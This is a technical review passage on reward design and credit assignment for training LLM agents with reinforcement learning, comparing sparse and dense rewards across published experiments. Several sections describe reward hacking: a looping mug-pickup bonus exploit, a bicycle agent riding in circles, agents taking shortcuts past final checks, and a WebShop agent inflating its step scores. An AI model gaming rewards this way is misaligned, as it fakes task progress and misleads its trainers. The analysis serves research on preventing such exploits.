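Other methods keep the completion reward but divide the credit more finely among individual steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which adds step-level comparisons to GRPO. Rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, so after the group has finished, GiGPO collects all the actions the agent took from each repeated state and compares what followed them.

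To make that comparison, GiGPO gives each action a *discounted return*. A reward that arrives k turns later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The step advantage is this return minus the average return of all actions taken from the same state, and the difference is optionally divided by the standard deviation of those returns. GiGPO then multiplies the step advantage by a weight ω, which Feng and colleagues set to 1, and adds it to the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout.

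The paper's example is a WebShop results page. In one rollout the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With γ = 0.95, the click on the first item is one turn from the reward, so its return is 0.95. The click on the second item is three turns away, so its return is 0.86. The click on "next page" has a return of 0. The mean is 0.60, so the step advantages before any division are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

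The ranking is right, but it depends on discounting, because with γ = 1 both clicks in the successful rollout would have a return of 1. The wrong click still has a positive advantage because the only alternative, from a failed rollout, was worse. More rollouts through the same page would give a better estimate.

GiGPO adds about half a second to a training step of roughly 363 seconds, because it only has to look up matching states. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, fewer than 35% of the step-level groups contained just one action. If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

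Matching states is harder when the agent sees only part of the environment. According to *TAPO* (2026), GiGPO groups steps by identical observations. The reply "Nothing happens." could follow a failed command at the cabinet or at the sink, so this method would group the two steps even though the best next action differs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that noise or small differences can make identical states look different, and suggest approximate matching.

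### Credit in hindsight

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, works backwards from the outcome. It compares how likely an action was in general with how likely it was in the cases that ended well:

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Here h is the probability of action a in state s among rollouts that succeed. If the agent opens the cabinet in 20% of its visits to a state, but in 50% of the visits that lead to success, then ρ = 2.5 and the action deserves extra credit. By Bayes' rule, ρ is also the chance of success after the action divided by the overall chance of success from that state, so a value above 1 means that the action made success more likely.

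Estimating h is hard because a language model can write almost any string and rarely repeats one exactly. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to make the estimate. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. It divides this score by the average score over the rollout, multiplies the result by the discounted reward, normalises the product, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. If the hindsight term for an action in a successful rollout is negative, HCAPO sets it to zero.

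The rollout average is a rough substitute for π(a | s). A routine command that is easy for the model to predict can score above average even if conditioning on the outcome did not raise its probability, so the ratio partly measures predictability.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of situation and action by meaning. An encoder maps each pair to a point, placing pairs with similar meanings close together. The method, HPO, compares the distribution of the current policy's points with that of points from successful rollouts, and gives higher scores to regions more typical of success. Evidence about one search query can then inform the score of another that has the same intent but different wording.

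When every rollout in a group fails, all the returns are zero, so GiGPO and HCAPO have no differences to learn from. One variant of HPO can still score such a group, because it compares the agent's actions with a stored set of successes from the starting model. That set exists only if the starting model sometimes succeeded.

### Rewards found by search

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) present DERL, a method that trains a second model to design the reward. This model, a proposer with 0.5 billion parameters, combines a few basic scores into an arithmetic formula. In the text environments, it uses four scores. The first, g₁, is 1 if the task succeeds, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the rollout. The step scores come from tagging rules like those of Zhang and colleagues.

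For each proposed formula, a separate agent trains on 80% of the training tasks. The agent's success rate on the other 20% becomes the proposer's reward, and GRPO updates the proposer to favour formulas that produce better agents. Finally, a fresh agent trains on all the tasks with the best formula. The search takes a lot of compute. On ALFWorld it ran for 16 rounds, and each formula in each round needed its own 40-epoch training run. A version that uses less compute divides one fixed amount of training into rounds and carries the best agent from each round into the next.

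One formula that Cheng and colleagues give is

g₁ + g₂ · (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

If the step scores lie between 0 and 1, failed rollouts earn at most 0.5 under this formula and successful ones earn at least 0.67. Success therefore always earns more than failure, although nothing in the search requires that. The search selects for completion only indirectly, through success on the held-back tasks. Those tasks are a random sample of the same training set, so the search does not directly test how a formula affects other kinds of task.

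### How an agent can exploit a bonus

Suppose the trainer of the mug agent adds a bonus of 0.1 every time the agent picks up the mug. In the original episode, the agent picks it up once, finishes the task and earns 1.1. In another episode, it picks up the mug on its fourth turn, then keeps putting it down and picking it up until the 30-turn limit. It picks up the mug 14 times and earns 1.4 without washing it. In a group with both rollouts, GRPO would reinforce the loop and discourage the rollout that finishes the task. Without a turn limit, the agent could earn more by picking up and putting down the mug forever than by finishing.

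This has happened in practice. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Giving the bonus only once stops the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts score higher. Bonuses on every step are riskier, because they can favour longer rollouts or a delayed finish.

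### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that an agent cannot exploit in this way. The trainer chooses a *potential function* Φ that gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, the trainer adds this term to the reward:

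F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, F is the change in potential. If Φ is 0.1 while the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise, picking up the mug adds 0.1 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 0.1, so a loop that returns to the same state adds nothing overall.

The theorem guarantees that the same policies are optimal with and without the added term, provided that the potential depends only on the state. Without discounting, every episode must also end eventually, whatever the agent does, and the end state must have a potential of zero.

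The proof compares actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the most that the agent can expect to earn if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q*. With the added term, the corresponding value is

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

because every later potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remaining Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same equation holds for the value of any policy, so a policy that is close to optimal with the added term is also close to optimal without it.

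*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A trainer who knows more about the particular environment may still be able to use other bonuses safely.

The condition that the potential be zero at the end state is easy to miss. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent can end an episode in one of two states, with rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, then without discounting the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward. To prevent this, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, even if it stops only because the agent has run out of turns.

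The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but not that training will find them quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning arbitrarily. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that knowing those values would require having already solved the task. Trainers can use an estimate and improve it during training, since the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

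### What the theorem means for groups

Consider a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and earns a completion reward R. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, its shaped total is

R + Σ_t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = R + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) = R − Φ(s₀)

Grześ derives the general form of this equation for a single rollout. In a group, all the rollouts start from the same state, so the trainer subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every one of them. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 while the agent holds the dirty mug, and 0.8 while it holds the clean one:

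| Rollout | Picks up mug | Cleans mug | Episode ends | Sum of added terms | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Runs out of turns with a clean mug | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Runs out of turns with a dirty mug | +0.3 | – | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Never finds the mug | – | – | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Subtracting 0.2 from every reward lowers the group's mean by 0.2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. GRPO and the leave-one-out method therefore compute the same advantages as before, and a group in which every rollout fails is still uninformative. Potential-based shaping has no effect on training that scores whole rollouts.

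A trainer can accidentally break this cancellation. If the added terms use γ = 0.99 but the trainer sums them without discounting, each rollout's total reward also falls by 1% of the potential of every state between the first and the last. This penalises the agent for spending time in promising states.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* offers an explanation for why shaping helps older methods and not GRPO. Many of those methods store an estimate of Q for each state and action, and shaping causes the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. GRPO stores no such estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

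### Shaping as a baseline for each state

Shaping can help if the trainer gives credit step by step, so that each action receives the sum of the rewards from its own turn onwards. The added terms then cancel to −Φ(s_t), which leaves a total of R − Φ(s_t) and makes the potential of the current state the baseline. Success is expected from the state with the clean mug in hand, which has a potential of 0.8, so a rollout that finishes from there gets only 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, while one that fails gets −0.8.

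GRPO uses one baseline for the whole rollout, roughly the chance of success at the start. Jiang and colleagues show that this baseline becomes a poor fit as rollouts get longer. The extra noise in the update grows with the square of the gap between the baseline used and the best one for the current state. In a search task, for example, the chance of answering correctly jumps after a successful query and drops after a failed one. They found that the gap could grow large as they allowed more turns, and in extreme cases a fixed baseline can make the update noisier than using no baseline.

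GiGPO also has a state-dependent baseline, but computes it by averaging over actual rollouts, so the trainer doesn't have to write a potential function. With γ below 1, faster routes get higher returns, so even a group in which every rollout succeeds can provide a training signal.

However, a baseline only reduces noise. If the agent always fails, the credit for each action is −Φ(s_t), which has no effect on average. To learn from failures, the trainer would have to credit an action with the immediate change in potential alone, such as +0.3 for picking up the mug, and ignore what happens later. That credit is only as accurate as the potential's estimate of the chance of success, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

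### Partial credit outside the guarantee

The guarantee therefore does not cover any extra reward that changes the advantages of whole rollouts. Such rewards include the share of tests passed, the summed step scores of *RLVMR*, and a potential that is not zero at the end. If the trainer in the table let the agent keep the potential of its last state, the agent would receive 0.6 more reward for running out of turns with a clean mug than for never finding the mug, which is ordinary partial credit.

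*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for single-turn reasoning. Its shaping terms for a complete response add up to a quality bonus for the final text. The paper presents this reward as preserving the optimal policy, but by Grześ's analysis, a final potential that varies between responses can change that policy.

A reward outside the guarantee can still be harmless. If an agent can always finish the task, and finishing always gives more reward than any partial result, the best policy still finishes. The danger is greater when success is uncertain. Suppose completing the task gives a reward of 1, and one strategy completes it half the time and otherwise gets nothing. A strategy that never completes the task but reliably gets 0.6 in partial credit has a higher average reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

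Adding reward terms can lower a model's accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for correct answers, it reached 59.1% accuracy. Adding a reward for the right format lowered this to 56.8%, and averaging four basic scores lowered it to 54.9%. One of the four scores rewards any output that contains the correct answer, so a model could earn it by listing several candidates. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, the same additions raised accuracy by about a point.

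### The case for each kind of reward

A completion reward gives the agent no measure of partial progress to exploit, but the success check itself can still be wrong. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit* describes agents that learn shortcuts to satisfy the final check and produce chains of evidence that do not support their answers. A search agent that guesses the correct answer earns the same reward of 1 as one that finds it by searching.

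The strongest reason to use a dense reward is that when every rollout in a group fails, partial credit can distinguish between the failures and move the agent towards its first success. Groups usually fail this way on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, try to combine the benefits of dense and completion-only rewards. They first train a network to score every step so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward. Many different sets of scores give the same total, so the network could predict outcomes well while crediting the wrong actions. They therefore use the dense scores only for exploration. They train a copy of the agent on these scores for a while, have it play the tasks, and replace the dense scores of its rollouts with completion rewards. The main agent trains on its own rollouts and the copy's, with about one in eight coming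 from the copy.

The main agent thus sees successes it might not have found itself, but its own reward depends only on completing the task. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 5.7 percentage points over GRPO on ALFWorld. The copy still has to complete some tasks for this to work, because a failed rollout gets a reward of 0 once the completion reward replaces its dense scores.

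## Experiments that compare sparse and dense rewards directly

Theory doesn't settle whether the extra signal from a dense reward is worth the risk of steering the agent away from finishing the task. Several studies have tested this by training the same model in the same environment with different rewards, and their results conflict. In one experiment, denser rewards raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. In another, the success rate was 14 points lower with denser rewards.

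One possible explanation is that reward density matters most when groups are small and the model rarely succeeds, because a completion reward then makes few groups informative. When most groups are informative, partial credit should add little. The cleanest test would be to train agents with each reward at several group sizes in one environment. None of the studies below did this, so the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

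The results of these comparisons also depend on how and when agents are measured. Some researchers score partial progress, which favours agents trained to make it. Others measure agents early in training, when a reward that speeds up learning may look better than it does at the end.

### Large groups, where partial credit adds little

In the CANOPY runs, Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using a completion reward and up to 50 turns per attempt. They used groups of 32 attempts per task, enough to make most AppWorld tasks informative early in training. The run took 259,200 attempts and 42 hours on 64 GPUs. The agent's completion rate on the standard test tasks, which are new but use the apps from training, rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

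Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time and retrained the model from scratch:

| Change to the recipe | Test tasks completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Reward the share of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Average the loss within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Drop the hardest training tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| Remove the KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
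| Use groups of 8 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Make two updates from each batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Partial credit made the least difference, lowering the score by 1.8 points. The researchers estimate that randomness in the test attempts gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 points, so luck in testing alone would not often produce a gap that large. But they trained each variant only once, and two runs of the same recipe might differ by more than 1.8 points. They call the loss "suggestive rather than established". The result is stronger evidence that partial credit has no large benefit than that it does slight harm.

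A large benefit would have been surprising here, because all-failure groups disappeared early in training. All the variants also ended with an average training reward above 0.93. They differed more in how well they generalised to new tasks than in how well they learned the training tasks.

The 16.4-point loss from smaller groups may partly reflect less training data, because the agent with groups of 8 ran 720 rollouts per step instead of 2,880, a quarter as many. This makes the loss weaker evidence that informative groups matter. Pu and colleagues therefore treat 16.4 points as an upper limit on the effect of group size itself.

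The finding that dropping the hardest tasks hurts performance contradicts an earlier result. The LOOP agent was trained in AppWorld without those tasks because they seemed to make training worse. Pu and colleagues attribute that result to LOOP's small groups, but this explanation is incomplete, because LOOP's partial credit could provide a signal even when every rollout in a group failed. Either the failed rollouts passed similar numbers of tests, or the partial credit rewarded unhelpful behaviour.

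### Small groups and rare success

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested nearly the opposite conditions in SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks in which an agent edits an existing project and a test suite checks the result. They trained Qwen3-8B on 90 tasks using GRPO with a group size of only four. The untrained model scored 0.04. Training raised the score to 0.042 when the reward was for passing the full test suite, and to 0.22 when the reward was the share of tests passed.

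Wang and Ammanabrolu label these numbers success rates, but they describe their SWE-Gym measure as the share of tests passed, which is what the dense reward trained the agent to increase. An agent could score higher by passing more tests per task without finishing any more tasks. The test set also had only 25 tasks. The experiment shows that partial credit can get learning started where a completion reward gives almost nothing, but not how many more tasks the agent finished.

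The partial credit also had to be accurate. When Wang and Ammanabrolu replaced the projects' own tests with tests written by language models, the agent scored only 0.072 with one model's tests and 0.093 with another's.

An almost all-or-nothing reward can still train a programming agent under better conditions. Pu and colleagues used their approach to train a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, with 5,639 training tasks and groups of 16. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The test problems came from projects not used in training.

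This model started with a much higher success rate and had four times as many attempts per group. Its reward was also not strictly sparse. Pu and colleagues gave −0.2 when the agent produced no usable patch and 0 when its patch failed the tests, so a group of failures could still contain two different scores. They did not report a comparison without that penalty.

### One update from the same rollouts

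In an ordinary training run, each agent collects its own rollouts, so a small early difference between two rewards can grow. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, avoided this by training every version of their agent on the same rollouts and stopping after one policy update. They used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent handles requests such as exchanging an item by calling tools that read and change a shop's database.

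For each random seed, an untrained Qwen3-14B attempted eight tasks six times each. Zhou and colleagues then trained separate copies of the model on these 48 rollouts. One copy learned from a completion reward, and the others from the share of the required database changes that the agent had made. They repeated the procedure with five seeds and tested the copies on new requests in the same shop:

| Reward used for the update | Average score |
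|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.522 |
| Completion reward | 0.484 |
| Dense, with equal credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Dense, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 |
| Dense, with credit only for turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Dense, with the same credit moved to random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

Models trained with the dense reward scored 0.079 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). The score again measures partial progress, as the share of required database fields that were correct at the end, but these models also completed 5.2 percentage points more of the tasks. The tests were noisy enough that retesting the same trained models changed some scores by more than 0.1. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by testing all the versions from one seed together.

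Rounding the dense reward to three levels kept 96% of its advantage over the completion reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from scoring some failures higher than others, and measuring progress more precisely added little. Under the completion reward, 65% of groups contained more than one distinct score, compared with 90% under the dense rewards.

Having fewer informative groups could explain why the completion reward helped less, but not why it made the model worse than before training. The cap on gradient size may be responsible. It took effect throughout training in every version, so all the updates were about equally large. The completion-reward updates drew on fewer informative groups, so their direction was probably less reliable, but they changed the model about as much. More updates might have averaged out the errors, so this experiment is weak evidence about the final result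 of a long run.

Giving credit only to turns that made measurable progress lost two thirds of the dense reward's advantage. In 98% of rollouts, all of this credit went to the one turn that changed the database, but a successful rollout needed a chain of five to eight tool calls. To exchange an item, for example, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and none of these lookups changes the database. Giving the credit to random turns instead worked about as well, so the problem was that most of the chain received no credit.

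Zhou and colleagues tested how spreading credit across turns affects ToolACE-2-8B, a model trained to use tools, on another tool-calling benchmark. They kept total credit fixed and used 20 seeds. Success was 4.8 percentage points lower when one turn received all the credit than when every turn shared it. The loss was 1.7 points when about three turns shared the credit, and there was no clear loss when all the tool calls shared it.

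A step reward can credit the earlier lookups if each action is rewarded for all the progress that follows it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it worked about as well as spreading the credit equally. *Tev* (2026) uses the same idea to train a 9-billion-parameter model on long generated tasks. Its progress reward raised S@1, a score for single attempts, by 0.04 over a reward given only at the end.

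### TextWorld at three reward densities

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied density more directly in TextWorld. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 3,000 episodes at each of three densities, using either PPO or the leave-one-out method. After 150 epochs, they measured the success rate on 100 new games of the same kind:

| Average steps per reward | PPO | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.29 | 0.29 |
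| 10.22 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The densest reward beat the completion reward under both methods. The medium-density reward raised success by 20 points under leave-one-out, but under PPO the agent did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that leave-one-out is less sensitive to reward density because its updates are unbiased.

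Each setting has only one reported result, with no measure of variation between runs. With 100 test games, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The gains of 17 and 20 points from the densest reward are therefore probably not due to the choice of test games, but PPO's poor result at medium density could come from one bad training run. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why a reward every three steps is worse than both a reward every ten steps and a reward at nearly every step.

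The training algorithm can matter more than the reward. On a different set of TextWorld games, a model with 1.5 billion parameters started at a success rate of 0.15. When rewarded only at the end of each game, it reached 0.88 with PPO, 0.51 with leave-one-out and 0.18 with GRPO. The completion reward was therefore not too sparse for this model, although the GRPO result alone could have suggested that it was.

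### Step rewards for the wrong actions

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report that a dense reward appeared to seriously harm the performance of an airline customer-service agent. They trained the agent on Tau-Bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, and tested it on 50 airline tasks from the newer version, with four attempts at each. Their 30-billion-parameter model completed 58% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 68% after training with a completion reward, and 54% after training with a dense one.

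The dense reward gave 1 for a tool call that matched the reference solution, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. Modecrua and colleagues then examined 5,952 rollouts and found that lookups were as common in failures as in successes, while database changes that did not match the reference occurred mostly in failures. The reward therefore gave credit for actions that did not distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones, and for some that were usually mistakes.

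Their remedy, iterative reward calibration, sets the reward for each type of action according to how strongly its presence correlates with success. The trainer then checks that the resulting advantages have the intended sign and repeats the process if they don't. Calibration reduced the reward for lookups to 0 and replaced the reward for unmatched database changes with a penalty of 0.1. Lookups get no bonus because failing agents also do them, even though a lookup can be essential to the task. They still share in the credit for the final outcome.

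With the calibrated reward, the agent reached 69.5%, 1.5 points above the completion reward, or three more successes in 200 attempts. A model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. It scored 63.8% before training, 64.6% with the completion reward, 57.3% with the original dense reward and 66.7% with a calibrated one. But Modecrua and colleagues report a range of 59.1% to 66.7% for this model with the calibrated reward, so whether it beat the completion reward depends on which result is used.

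The 14-point gap between 68% and 54% also can't be attributed to the rewards alone, because the completion-reward run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 60 steps and the dense run used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for 187 steps. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to the learning rate, 25% to the dense reward spreading the update over uninformative turns, and 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. These percentages are guesses, because they report no run that changes only the learning rate.

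There are reasons to doubt the 70%. The product of the learning rate and the number of steps is nearly the same for both runs, although this is a crude measure of how much training a model has had. A low learning rate also explains slow progress more easily than it explains a fall below the starting score. However, a third run that combined a completion reward with ordinary GRPO for 480 steps also ended at 54%. Two runs with completion rewards therefore differed by as much as the sparse and dense runs did, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reward density.

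### Faster learning and better final agents

A dense reward can improve an agent at first and then make it worse. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in WebShop using only dense rewards, which were step scores from their learned reward network. The model's success rate rose and then fell, while its average dense reward kept rising. The model was learning to earn high step scores in ways that no longer helped it buy the right product.

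Completion rewards don't guarantee steady improvement either, so a comparison of final scores depends on when each run stops. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained by Modecrua and colleagues got worse after about 70 steps with a completion reward, and the 64.6% they report comes from step 60. Wang and Ammanabrolu say that dense rewards speed up training in TextWorld, but their results on reward density are success rates after a fixed 150 epochs, which don't show which agent learned faster.

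RSPO, in which only an exploring copy of the agent trains on dense rewards, is meant to keep the early benefit without the later decline. Liu and colleagues trained each version for 150 steps with groups of 8 and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives success rates in the training environments, without RSPO and then with it:

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
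|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 → 74.7 | 78.4 → 80.2 | 65.1 → 70.6 | 68.5 → 75.0 |
| PPO | 68.0 → 76.6 | 80.7 → 83.1 | 57.3 → 69.3 | 70.6 → 74.0 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 → 90.4 | 92.4 → 95.3 | 67.4 → 75.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 |

Many of the gains from RSPO are no larger than the variation between seeds, which reached 7.8 points for one baseline, but all twelve averages improved, which would rarely happen by chance.

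RSPO also uses more data than the step count suggests. For every three updates of the main agent, GRPO runs 384 rollouts. Under the settings Liu and colleagues describe, RSPO runs 896, or 2.3 times as many: 336 for the main agent, 336 to train the copy and 224 to collect the copy's attempts.

A control experiment in WebShop shows that the extra data is probably not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the exploring copy on completion rewards instead of dense ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent then reached 64.1%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary GRPO and 70.6% for the full method. Replaying the agent's own older rollouts gave only 57.0%. Dense rewards therefore seem to have led the copy to useful behaviour that the main agent was not finding.

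RSPO's benefit depended on keeping the exploration short. In a separate set of runs, GRPO succeeded on 61.7% of WebShop tasks. RSPO succeeded on 66.4% when the copy made three updates before the trainer collected its rollouts, but it did no better than GRPO with five or ten updates. Adding enough random noise to the dense rewards also removed the gain. The agent succeeded on 64.1% of tasks when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but on 60.9% when it was 0.3.

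### Does the share of informative groups explain the results?

A model's starting success rate and the group size give an upper limit on the share of informative groups at the start of training. Four of the comparisons provide enough detail for an estimate:

| Comparison | Starting success | Group size | Informative groups | Dense minus sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, SWE-Gym | at most 4% | 4 | at most 15% | +18 points, in tests passed |
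| Zhou and colleagues, 14B model | 37% | 6 | 65% (measured) | +5 points, after one update |
| Modecrua and colleagues, 30B model | 58% | 4 | at most 86% | −14 points |
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 23% | 32 | at most 99.9% | −1.8 points |

The dense reward helped most where informative groups were rarest, as the explanation predicts. But the SWE-Gym measure favours the dense reward, and the learning rates confound Modecrua and colleagues' result. The other two comparisons differ in model, environment and length of training, so they can't establish a trend on their own.

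The RSPO results are a better test because they allow comparisons within one experiment. In ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did worst on tasks that involve placing two objects, and RSPO raised success on these from 41.0% to 65.9%. It also raised success on heating tasks from 59.5% to 73.1%. Success stayed at 81% on simple pick-and-place tasks and fell from 85.8% to 81.5% on cleaning tasks. Tasks with high success rates have less room to improve, which may explain part of this pattern.

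The 7-billion-parameter model also gained less in four of the six comparisons between model sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model already finds enough different ways to succeed. It gained slightly more in the other two comparisons, GRPO in WebShop and GiGPO in ALFWorld.

A dense reward does not always help when success is rare. Zhou and colleagues found no difference between sparse and dense rewards for a model with 4 billion parameters, even though it rarely completed the full chain of tool calls. They also found no usable effect for Llama-3.1-8B, which completed only 2% of the tasks. Their dense reward counts database changes, so an agent that never makes a correct change receives 0 under both rewards. A dense reward is therefore useful only if failed rollouts differ in what it measures.

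*Tev* reports a larger advantage for its progress reward with a 27-billion-parameter model than with a 9-billion-parameter one. If the larger model succeeds more often, one would expect the opposite. The PPO results in TextWorld need a different explanation, because PPO doesn't compare rollouts within groups.

Task length may matter separately. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter agent that sees images of its surroundings. Adding rewards for subgoals and penalties for invalid actions raised success from 46% to 60% on long household tasks, but by only 2.1 points on shorter tasks with a robot arm. Both tests used kinds of instruction left out of training. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail and spread the credit over more actions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

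LOOP, which was trained with partial credit and groups of six, completed 71.3% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. The agent that Pu and colleagues trained with a completion reward and groups of eight completed 63.1%. The difference is a further hint that the explanation is right, but LOOP also used a different model with more than twice as many parameters.

Pu and colleagues tried partial credit only with groups of 32. Repeating their run with partial credit and groups of 8 would test much more directly whether denser rewards compensate for a shortage of informative groups. If the agent recovered most of the 16.4 points it lost with smaller groups, that would be strong evidence that they do. If it recovered little, the loss would more likely come from having a quarter of the data, or from giving partial credit for steps that don't help finish the task.

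## Tests on new rooms and harder tasks in a familiar environment

The comparisons of sparse and dense rewards mostly tested agents on new tasks like the ones they had trained on. Researchers often use the same kind of test to argue that a trained agent generalises. They may put a familiar task in a new room or set harder tasks in the same environment. In both cases the commands and rules stay the same, so an agent can reuse most of what it has learned about how the environment works.

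### Embodied Planner-R1

In June 2025, Fei and colleagues reported some of the highest scores on such tests for their agent, Embodied Planner-R1. They trained it from Qwen2.5-7B with Interactive Policy Optimization, their turn-level version of GRPO, using a completion reward, groups of five and no demonstrations.

The researchers then gave the agent one attempt at each test task. In ALFWorld it completed 139 of the 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 129 of the 134 in new rooms. For comparison, they trained the same model in three ways that use expert demonstrations. SFT only imitates the demonstrations, NAT also learns from failed rollouts, and ETO, which Song and colleagues developed, learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts. They also tested GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, with a prompt and no further training. The table gives scores in per cent:

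| Agent | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | Change | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 58.6 | 52.2 | −6.3 | 59.6 | 56.8 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 30.0 | 32.1 | +2.1 | 28.0 | 16.1 | −11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 80.7 | 79.1 | −1.6 | 68.8 | 55.7 | −13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NAT | 63.6 | 66.4 | +2.8 | 58.6 | 49.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ETO | 84.3 | 79.9 | −4.4 | 55.1 | 57.3 | +2.2 |
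| Embodied Planner-R1 | 99.3 | 96.3 | −3.0 | 83.7 | 76.2 | −7.5 |

The agent learned, in part, to stop wasting turns. Invalid actions had almost disappeared by the end of training in ALFWorld, as they had in ScienceWorld, and the text the agent wrote per rollout fell from about 750 tokens to 450. This skill should carry over fully to new rooms, because a command that works only next to the sink in one kitchen has the same restriction in every other kitchen.

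### The drop between familiar and new rooms

Fei and colleagues treat the small drop in new rooms as evidence of strong generalisation, but they report it as 3.66% in the abstract and 3.33% in the main text, while the ALFWorld success rates differ by 3.02 percentage points. The 3.33% figure is an average of the relative changes in the six task types. For example, ETO's success rate on two-object tasks fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, or about 15 percentage points, but the average uses the relative drop of 24.72%. It also gives each type equal weight, although the unseen set has 31 cleaning tasks and only 17 two-object tasks. Fei and colleagues do not explain the 3.66% figure.

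The choice of measure affects the comparison with ETO. Averaged over task types, ETO's score fell by 7.34 points in new rooms and Embodied Planner-R1's by 3.33, so ETO appears to lose more than twice as much. In overall success rate, the drops were 4.4 and 3.0 points.

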